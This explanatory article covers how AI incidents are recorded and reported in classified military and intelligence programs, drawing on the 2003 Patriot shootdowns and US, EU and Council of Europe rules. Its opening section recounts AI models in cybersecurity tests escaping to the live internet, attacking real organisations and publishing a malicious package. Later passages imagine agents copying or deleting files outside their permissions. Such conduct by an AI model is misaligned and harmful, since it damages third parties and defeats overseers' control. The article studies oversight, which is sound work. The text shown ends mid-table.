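# Safety reporting from classified military and intelligence AI programs

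## Why incidents in secret AI programs are hard to report

Safety reporting from classified AI programs means recording AI incidents in secret military and intelligence work and passing the records to people who can act on them. In an AI incident, an AI system causes harm, fails materially or acts outside its approved limits. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. Civil aviation, nuclear power and medicine have collected such reports for decades, and AI companies have begun to publish some of their own. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now run much of the same technology, but the law limits who may read about their work, and a report of a failure is usually as secret as the program itself.

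Accidents in 2026 show how much can become public when no such limits apply. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found three incidents by 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. In each test, the company had instructed a model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about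 an hour. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the attacks.

The July account was partly wrong. Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational error because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. By September its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, and Anthropic (2026) revised its explanation to say that the models had read the evidence selectively and pursued their task recklessly. By then the company had also found a fourth incident and widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. It released the transcript of the package attack and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to records and employees. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos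 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

If the same thing had happened on a classified network, the model would more likely have strayed into another government system than into a stranger's company, because such networks have no ordinary connection to the internet. Probably none of it would have become public by any routine path. The agency would have had to decide whether a victim without a clearance could learn who had broken in. METR's staff would have needed clearances and a reason for access that the agency accepted. Outsiders could not have tested the first explanation, and any correction would also have stayed secret. The incident also could not have prompted a search by people who never heard of it, and Anthropic went looking only because OpenAI had published.

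### How the secrecy rules work

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people who have a security clearance and a need to know it. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the aim as lowering the chance that unauthorised people or foreign nations obtain government information and use it to harm the United States. Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), set out a uniform American system. Its preamble acknowledges both the public's claim to know what its government does and the need to keep some defence matters secret. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage they expect its release to cause.

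A security clearance alone does not give someone access to a classified incident report. According to the IT Law Wiki, a reader must show eligibility to the agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Need to know means that the reader's own work requires that particular information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance on one drone program therefore has no automatic right to see another program's failure reports, even if both drones run the same software.

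A special access program is a secret US program with tighter limits on who may know of it than its classification level alone requires. Managers admit people by name, and sometimes the program's existence is also secret. A safety officer may therefore not know about a program they should be receiving safety reports from.

A national security system is a US government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. These systems have separate rules from other federal systems, and most US rules on government AI do not apply to them.

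The 2009 order also barred officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. This helps less than it might, because an honest report of an AI failure will often contain something properly secret, such as the sensor that supplied the data or the place where the system was working, and the embarrassing part then stays secret too.

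### Who could receive a report

The unit using an AI system is usually the first to learn of an incident. Its members already have access, so secrecy does not stop them from writing it down, but they may not recognise a bad output as a fault worth recording. The agency's safety staff can compare incidents across units if each program gives them access. An inspector general is a watchdog inside a US agency who has access to secret material and reports to the agency's head and to Congress. Of the offices that can report outside the chain of command, this one is the closest to the unit.

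Legislators can read classified reports, but in practice this access is mainly limited to members of the committees that oversee defence and intelligence. They control funding and legislation, but someone has to tell them a report exists before they can ask for it. A court hears of an incident only when someone brings a case, and a government can ask the judge to exclude secret evidence. The public, including the families of anyone killed and the researchers and engineers who build similar systems, learns of incidents through an official release, a leak, or damage too visible to deny.

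Allies may be using the same system or fighting alongside it, but telling them about an incident takes a separate decision to release secrets to another government. A short message to a rival could keep it from mistaking an accidental launch or a stray drone for an attack. The order in which people are told isn't fixed, so an ally whose soldiers have died may hear before any legislator does.

### What civilian AI law leaves out

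Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The EU AI Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported to national regulators, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems in so far as anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Amendments in 2026 left this exemption in place.

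The EU AI Act excludes only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that is sold to the public and also used by an army stays under the Act for its public uses, so a fault common to both uses could still reach a regulator through the civilian side. *Recital 24* bases the exclusion on the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states, and on public international law, which already governs defence policy. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* predicts that other laws will narrow the exception somewhat, and notes that national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security.

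The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3(2) frees a state from applying the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). A state could still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, but Article 3(4) excludes defence altogether: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, so it is not specific to AI.

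The national security clause in the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI exempts states from the convention's nearest equivalents to incident reporting. Article 16 calls for states to document adverse impacts, and Article 25(2) has them exchange information about AI with significant positive or negative effects on human rights. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a blanket exemption that covers private firms as well as agencies. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, similarly complained that the treaty's broad wording and caveats put its enforceability in doubt.

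The closest thing to a public register in the United States is the annual inventory of federal AI uses. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires an inventory from each agency "except for the Department of Defense and elements of the Intelligence Community". Section 1(a)(iii) also excludes AI used as a component of a national security system, whichever agency owns it. According to FedScoop, the resulting public list has about 3,600 entries, none from the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. Agencies that must file an inventory may not withhold an entry to conceal error or prevent embarrassment.

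The Department's AI office, the CDAO, attributes the exemption to a statute, the Advancing American AI Act. The CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* adds that the Department was building an internal inventory similar to those required of other agencies. The CDAO made that statement under a policy that the budget director later replaced with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Section 1(c) of the new policy excludes AI in national security systems, and a footnote refers agencies to separate defence and intelligence policies, which a later section covers. The Department must still report any waivers of the new policy's safety practices that it grants for AI outside national security systems, because OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies from reporting them.

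Ending the inventory exemption would have only a limited effect on incident reporting, because the inventory form has fields for testing, monitoring and fail-safes but none for incidents.

### AI on classified American networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, then one with Oracle hours later. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* permits "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Department's grades for systems that hold classified data. Its broad stated purposes are combining data, improving situational awareness and supporting decisions in combat.

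According to the same announcement, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Department's general AI platform, in five months. By September, the platform had passed two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The May announcement gives no figures on errors, and because GenAI.mil is unclassified, its numbers are little evidence of what happens in secret programs.

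Officials' remarks have added a few more facts. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the dispute behind the move, in which Anthropic wanted contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Department insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes. Michael said that the Department had earlier relied on a single model, and that military users of Maven, a Palantir system, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The public therefore knows which suppliers are present and roughly which is gaining ground, but almost nothing about how well the models work.

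Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained of the same gap in a July letter to the defence secretary. She wrote that the Department had given neither legislators nor the public meaningful details of the contracts, testing or safeguards, despite a request in March. She asked whether AI helps to select targets and how the Department checks the accuracy of what it produces. She also requested the contract language, and unclassified answers as far as practicable. Without answers to such questions about ordinary use, legislators are in no position to ask about errors, such as how often a system has helped to select the wrong target.

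### The arguments over secrecy

Failure reports are unusually dangerous if they leak. A good one explains what the system was supposed to do, the conditions in which it failed, and why it failed, which is close to what an enemy would need to make it fail again. If an image-recognition system mistakes one vehicle for another in snow, engineers can use that finding to fix the system, but an enemy could use it to disguise vehicles. Logs can expose an informant or an intercepted channel by showing what the system was reading, and times and places can expose an operation.

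Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, that an adversary can assemble a secret from declassified pieces that each look harmless. He also worried that an adversary might obtain through partners with weak cybersecurity what it could not steal from American systems. Anthropic had no state secrets at stake, but it still withheld most of its transcripts in July to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

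One argument for telling more people about failures is that testing doesn't catch them all. Wei and Heim draw on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures in complex systems are inevitable over time, so much of the learning has to come after release. Information about failures is also scattered. In a study they cite of aircraft striking wildlife, at least ten reporting channels besides the main one contributed to the US aviation regulator's records. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had already filed. Need-to-know rules make it harder to combine such information because fewer people see more than one part of it. Eight companies supply the classified networks, so a fault found in one program may well be present in others.

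The Department's leaders think the present system hides too much. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to help classify documents. According to Lawrence, Feinberg blamed outdated procedures in his memorandum for incorrect classifications, data trapped in separate compartments and a loss of public trust. Wallin broadly agreed, and doubted that the vast majority of the information was so sensitive. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill introduced in the Senate the same month that would require large AI contractors to report incidents to the Department within days. The Department would then know more about incidents, though people outside it might not.

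Much of this disagreement comes from people having different readers in mind. The gravest harms that secrecy prevents would come from an adversary reading the report, but much of the safety benefit comes from letting another cleared program, or the company that built the model, read it. This is a strong reason to share reports widely among cleared people, but a weaker reason to publish them. The case for publication rests more on accountability to voters and to people the system has harmed.

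Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a penalty do not volunteer their mistakes. Agencies can fairly cite this as a reason to keep reports confidential, but they can protect witnesses from punishment and still let an independent reader see the reports. The prospect of outside review can also improve the search for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident, which its first search had missed, while assembling transcripts to give to METR.

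## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The US armed forces have long investigated accidents in a way that protects witnesses from punishment for what they say. Two shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq show how well this process works when an automated weapon makes a mistake. On 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home.

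Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks missiles and aircraft and fires interceptors at them. Its operators watch a digital map on which icons mark objects as friend, foe or unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. In 2003 the software applied criteria that people had programmed, so it was much simpler than the AI now on classified networks. But its operators, like people who work with many AI systems today, had to decide quickly whether to believe its output.

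### How the crews came to fire

The Patriot batteries' task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, noted that the batteries had no air defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably failed before the aircraft encountered the Patriot battery. In IFF, a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. Ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start, and it passed. But the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely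 explanation was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and had no reason to suspect a fault.

As the Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

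The battery interrogated the track in Mode 4 and got no reply. It could not try Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

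The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They fired under their rules of engagement, and the missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet.

The F/A-18 crossed a better connected part of the network, and the connections made the misidentification worse. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) follows the summary released by US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading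 for it and the unit it was defending. Operators in all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

Central Command did not explain why the batteries made the original mistake. The batteries' agreement was weak evidence because two batteries with the same type of radar and software can easily make the same error. The Defense Science Board wanted air defence systems to share more data, which would have helped the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado. In White's case, the units did share their information, but it was wrong.

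According to the Board, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about as many false missile detections as there were real missiles. Because some 60 Patriot units were deployed, the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even very rare failures could kill someone.

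The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. People still gave the order to fire in both cases. A former Pentagon test chief told the Los Angeles Times that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. That is true, but neither crew believed it was firing at one, so a rule against shooting at aircraft would not have stopped them. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

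### The ordinary US accident system

The US military uses the term "mishap" for an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or damage. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) sets the governing rules, and the Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07* listed it as still active in May 2026. The 2011 rules replaced an instruction from 2000, so the investigators of 2003 worked under earlier wording.

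A unit starts with two questions. Did an event result in death, injury, illness or property damage? And was the outcome intended? The event is a mishap only if the answers are yes and no. The unit then checks a list of exemptions, which covers such things as enemy action and expected damage during authorised tests, and assigns a class. The Naval Safety Command publishes the current thresholds, in effect since October 2019:

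| Class | Property damage | Death, injury or illness |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to just under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people admitted to hospital |
| C | $60,000 to just under $600,000 | Injury that costs working time beyond the day or shift on which it happened |
| D | $25,000 to just under $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |
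| E | Any smaller amount | Any other injury |

The deaths alone would make either shootdown a Class A mishap today. The Department's instruction still lists an older Class A damage threshold of $2 million. It also excludes drones under 1,320 pounds from the destroyed-aircraft rule, so the loss of a small autonomous drone can rank well below Class A if no one is hurt.

Deadlines depend on the kind of event. The unit's parent organisation must tell the federal workplace safety regulator within eight hours of learning that a mishap has killed a civilian employee. It must report a serious explosives accident to the Department's explosives safety board within 24 hours, and friendly fire within 48 hours to US Joint Forces Command, which the Department closed later in 2011. The Department's central safety office must receive details of other Class A mishaps within 45 days. Families must be told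 that investigations exist and which reports will follow. The instruction sets no deadline for telling Congress or an ally.

#### Two investigations of one event

Serious mishaps usually get two separate investigations. A safety investigation exists only to prevent a recurrence. A legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, discipline and public disclosure. Nobody may serve on both investigations of the same mishap, but safety investigators must give the legal investigators physical evidence and facts that are not privileged.

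Privilege here means legal protection from disclosure. It covers what witnesses say under an explicit promise of confidentiality, and the investigators' own thinking, including their findings on cause and their recommendations. Investigators may promise confidentiality only to individual witnesses who need it. The military may not use privileged material to discipline anyone or to settle who is liable, and may not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. In practice, outsiders often cannot get the best account of why something failed.

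Even Congress has little access. The chair and senior minority member of each armed services committee can personally request a briefing, during which they can read the parts of the report they asked for. They may not share what they read with other members or their own staff. Under the instruction, findings can become public after 30 years if their release would not harm national defence or the privilege.

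Privilege and classification are separate restrictions. A safety report may be privileged even if it contains no secrets, and a legal report may contain a lot of classified detail even though it is intended partly for the public. Both restrictions could apply to an incident in a secret program, and removing one would leave the other in place.

Separate rules cover friendly fire, defined as mistaken or accidental attacks by US or friendly forces on their own side, including attacks that damage only equipment. Each case needs both a legal and a safety investigation, regardless of the size of the loss. The combatant commander, who is in charge of US forces in the region, convenes the legal investigation. The service that suffered most of the loss normally runs the safety investigation, so under today's rules the Navy would run the one into White's case, even though the Army fired. If only allied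 forces were hurt, the commander chooses which US service investigates, and the Americans consult among themselves before deciding what part the ally will play.

### What the two governments published

Both governments quickly acknowledged the Patriots' role. A British spokesman confirmed on the day of the Tornado's loss that a Patriot battery had engaged it, according to PBS NewsHour's *British Fighter Downed by American Patriot Missile* (2003). Within about two days of White's disappearance, SpaceDaily carried a US release saying that a Patriot "may have downed" his jet. Later that month, Central Command said it believed a Patriot had done so, CBS News reported.

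Explanations took far longer. Britain and Central Command published their explanations of the Tornado shootdown on 14 May 2004, almost 14 months after it happened. Central Command released its summary on the F/A-18 in December 2004, more than 20 months after that shootdown. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the head of the command, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know its outcome.

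The American and British accounts explain the Tornado shootdown differently. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's IFF. It found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody. The British summary listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, IFF procedures, and the battery's isolated operation. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

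The two accounts are compatible, because a working transponder would have prevented the launch. But someone who read only the American version would conclude that Britain needed to repair its aircraft, and might not realise that Patriot also needed changing.

Central Command's summary on White's jet gave less detail about causes. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, without specifying which ones. The Washington Post reported that no one would be disciplined in this case either. The Defense Science Board's summary adds that Patriot had classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile in one of the incidents. This was presumably White's F/A-18, since the Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

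The Board published its unclassified summary in January 2005 and kept the full report classified. Its members included retired officers and engineers from industry and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and they heard from the Army, Navy, Air Force, National Security Agency and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon. The summary has only three pages of text and does not reconstruct either shootdown. The Board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that the military had seen the same problem in many training exercises. It was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting repair. The Board saw the missing reply as part of a known and general weakness, whereas Central Command had presented it as a fault in one British aircraft.

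None of these documents gives the speed or angle of descent at which Patriot classified an object as a missile, information an enemy might have wanted. The British summary still states that the criteria were too broad and explains why, so much of what other users needed to learn could be published. According to a Ministry of Defence (2003) notice, the ministry writes such summaries in non-technical language and presents them to Parliament after the full inquiry ends.

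Journalists obtained some of what the official accounts omitted. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Dallas station CBS 11, Riggs (2004) reported hundreds of false missile tracks that did not appear in the Army's published account of the war. Riggs also asked whether chronic problems in the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death. A British newspaper account reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, described the crew that shot down the Tornado as inexperienced. The Ministry of Defence said the crew was fully trained, but for the wrong threats. Both descriptions may be right, but outsiders could not tell without the American report.

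More recent shootdowns have followed a similar course. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024, and the Navy released its investigation about a year later (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) drew much more detail from that release than Central Command had offered in 2004, including a radio call of "Stop shooting at us." The investigating officer recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units. The Navy had relieved the ship's captain but declined to specify any other discipline.

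### What Britain was told

Britain received much more information than the public did. According to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF board worked in parallel with US Army investigators, who shared information openly. The board had the wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder, and witness statements from both British and American personnel. It wrote that it could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. This probably explains why the fullest public account of what went wrong inside an American battery is a British document.

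Britain had access to evidence and could change its own aircraft, but it did not control the American repairs. The head of RAF Strike Command called for British aircraft to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after each take-off. The board's only recommendations about the American side were that the US legal and safety boards receive its full report and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did. Britain apparently did not yet know what the US Army would change.

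The published summary covers only the British inquiry. It omits the US boards' reports, the text of the rules of engagement and the exact classification criteria. Some information was withheld for reasons unrelated to military secrecy. In its notice on the two deaths, *Operations in Iraq* (2003), the Ministry of Defence withheld further details at the request of both families.

The current US instruction would handle such a case more formally. It calls for a single combined safety board when a mishap involves a foreign nation, with a NATO procedure for aircraft. The United States can share privileged material with an ally's safety agency only under a reciprocal agreement, and it cannot share statements made under a promise of confidentiality. If the ally's law would not protect the report as American law does, US investigators on a combined board are not allowed to promise confidentiality.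 An American operator might then say less to a combined board than to an all-American one.

In March 2026, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters within the previous day. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* found that neither government would explain the shootdowns until the investigation ended. Anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, while most observers suspected a Patriot. The United States was better placed to find the cause than Britain had been in 2003, because it supplies Kuwait with the weapons and training and could examine much of the system without asking Kuwait.

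### AI failures that leave no wreck

The shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18 were impossible to overlook because three men were dead, two aircraft were missing, and search parties and families were asking why. Many AI incidents would lack such obvious signs.

Suppose an AI system confuses two people with similar names in an intelligence summary, and an analyst notices a week later. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, so the mishap procedure ends at its first question. The instruction suggests that the unit consider treating such an event as a near miss. Its definition of a near miss covers this error, but each service writes its own rules for near misses, and the instruction doesn't assign near misses a class or a deadline.

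If the analyst does not notice and a commander orders a strike on the wrong man, the second question becomes hard to answer. The missile went where the commander meant it to go, so one could argue that the outcome was intended. The friendly-fire rules remove this difficulty when the victims are soldiers or civilians working alongside them, but they do not cover local residents. Those deaths fall under a separate kind of review, covered in the section on Minab.

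An AI agent that exceeds its permissions is also hard to classify. If it copies files from a program it has no authority to enter, nothing is damaged, and the agency would probably treat the event as a security breach and look for a culprit rather than a software fault. If the agent deletes files, the staff hours spent restoring them might count as a repair cost, because the instruction includes working time in repair costs. But the instruction's definition of property damage lists facilities, equipment, property and materiel, not data, so a unit could reasonably decide either way.

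Even a unit that wanted to report the event would have to use a format that doesn't suit it. The six standard categories are aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicles, ground and afloat, with none for software. The minimum data must include a coded account of human error, but the instruction doesn't require one for software error. The 48-hour limit for friendly fire runs from the event, which suits a crash but makes little sense for an error that someone discovers weeks later.

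Ranking events by the harm they cause also hides faults that have been harmless so far. The same false track is a near miss if the crew holds fire and a Class A mishap if it shoots. Between the two fatal shootdowns, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The Associated Press reported that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Apart from the friendly-fire rules, the event's class would therefore depend on the price of a radar. In 2024 Gettysburg shot down one jet and narrowly missed a second. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the near miss, drawing on the investigation into the shootdown.

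The military already knew from its exercises that Mode 4 was unreliable, but no one with the authority to fix it had treated the problem as urgent, so better recording alone would not have saved White or the Tornado's crew. An AI reporting system could fail in the same way if it collected near misses but did not require anyone to act on them.

The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents happened, even with wreckage, recorders and surviving witnesses. An AI incident may leave only logs, and a unit that does not consider the event a mishap has little reason to preserve them.

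Some of the existing system would suit AI well. Investigators may already promise confidentiality after mishaps involving complex systems, so an operator could admit to trusting a bad output without fear that the admission would end up in a disciplinary file. The services must also share mishap data on similar equipment. A contractor that signs a nondisclosure agreement can see privileged findings for a specific safety purpose, but not confidential witness statements. News of a fault in a model used by several programs could therefore reach both its other users and its maker. But the unit must first call the event a mishap, unless the newer AI-specific rules require a report anyway.

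## Rules for recording AI incidents in defence and intelligence agencies

In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a policy asking defence and intelligence agencies to record AI incidents in secret programs, even if nothing broke. It did so under National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a presidential order on AI in national security. President Trump revoked both the policy and the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and ordered replacements by September and October. As of early December none appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any rule now requires agencies to record AI failures that the ordinary mishap system would miss.

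### The October 2024 framework

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* covered AI used as a component of a national security system, which the civilian AI rules exclude. It grouped AI by how agencies used it and applied most of its requirements to the riskier uses.

It banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not take humans out of the steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The ban applied to using AI with "the intent or purpose" of doing these things, so a system that profiled people by accident would not clearly have broken it.

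The framework allowed "high-impact" uses of AI but required safeguards for them. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, civil liberties, safety and similar interests. The framework presumed that software was high-impact if it labelled someone a suspected terrorist, tracked people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, or served as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. Separate safeguards covered AI that affected the government's own staff, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis. For all other uses, the framework only encouraged agencies to apply the same safeguards.

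Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks and test it in realistic conditions, and was expected to document how it might fail. Someone outside the development team also had to evaluate it where practicable. Once the system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring it and show the results to the system's operators. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until about late April 2025, so these duties were in force for little more than 13 months.

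A footnote excluded AI in controlled tests that agencies ran to meet the framework's own testing requirements. If a model under test had reached another agency's live system, much as Anthropic's models reached real companies in 2026, officials could have argued that the framework did not apply. A critic could have replied that a test connected to a live network isn't controlled.

#### Reporting by operators

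Agencies using high-impact AI had to maintain "appropriate processes and protections" for operators and other staff to report "unsafe, anomalous, inappropriate, or prohibited uses". This wording refers to how people use AI, and seems intended more for misconduct than for malfunction. An operator who saw an approved system behave strangely in an approved task could probably still have reported it as an anomalous use.

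The 2024 framework also required agencies to update their whistleblower protections so that anyone who used AI for military or intelligence purposes could report AI "improperly harming civil liberties, privacy, and safety" to oversight officials. These protections covered more people than the rule for operators because they applied regardless of the category of use. But they concerned harm, which near misses by definition do not cause.

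#### Recording by oversight officials

Each agency had to have officials to oversee the privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety of its AI. The framework listed tasks that "should be considered" for these officials, and the last was to "Document AI misuse, AI incidents, and lessons learned." An agency could therefore have considered this task and not assigned it. The framework also did not define an AI incident, so two agencies could have kept very different records of the same fault.

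The rules on misuse were firmer and required agencies to have procedures for reporting, investigating and correcting it. The listed tasks included telling the agency's leaders and its chief AI officer and, where appropriate, the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence or the president's national security adviser. A malfunction with no culprit might have been recorded only in the oversight official's file. The shootdown of the Tornado was that kind of failure, so a rule about misuse would have covered little of it.

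The framework set no deadline for reporting incidents, but it did set one for reporting waivers. A chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver, if following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to tell the agency's leaders immediately and the national security adviser within three days. The practices that an officer could waive included the protected channel for operators.

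#### What reached anyone else

Agencies had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI, with the purpose, benefits and risks of each use. The inventory did not have to cover past failures. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence also had to publish the number of waivers each year, without secret details.

The oversight officials had to report on their work to the head of the agency at least once a year. The report was to be public as far as secrecy allowed, with a classified annex if necessary. It could have described incidents, but an account of how the agency reviewed its risk procedures would also have met the requirement.

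In the earlier example of the two people with similar names, the use would have counted as high-impact if the error had led the software to label an innocent man a suspected terrorist. The analyst who noticed could have reported it with some protection, and an oversight official would probably have recorded it. That is more than the mishap system offers. But the framework did not require the official to warn other agencies with the same software, the company that built it, or the man himself. No agency seems to have published a count of the incidents it recorded.

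### NSPM-11 and the documents it ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) immediately rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy. For at least that long, no government-wide policy required agencies to document AI incidents in national security systems. Some agencies may have kept their internal rules, since the memorandum directs them to revise these only after the new guidance is issued.

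Section 6(b) of NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, remedying and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. Spillage is the escape of classified data onto a system not approved to hold it. No other part of the memorandum uses the term, so the definition imposes no duty on anyone. It may be left over from an earlier draft or meant for the documents that were to follow.

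Even if those documents adopt it, the definition is a poor fit for some of the worst failures. Its steps do not include telling anyone. It also describes failure as something getting worse or going missing. In 2003, Patriot's software applied its criteria as written and had not degraded, but the criteria were too broad. An AI agent that enters a program without authority may likewise be performing very well.

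Five of the documents that NSPM-11 ordered could affect how agencies handle incidents:

| Document | Who must produce it | Due in 2026 | Instructions that bear on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September | Must include "implementation and reporting requirements" |
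| Classified annex | Not stated | 3 September | Covers "sensitive national security issues" |
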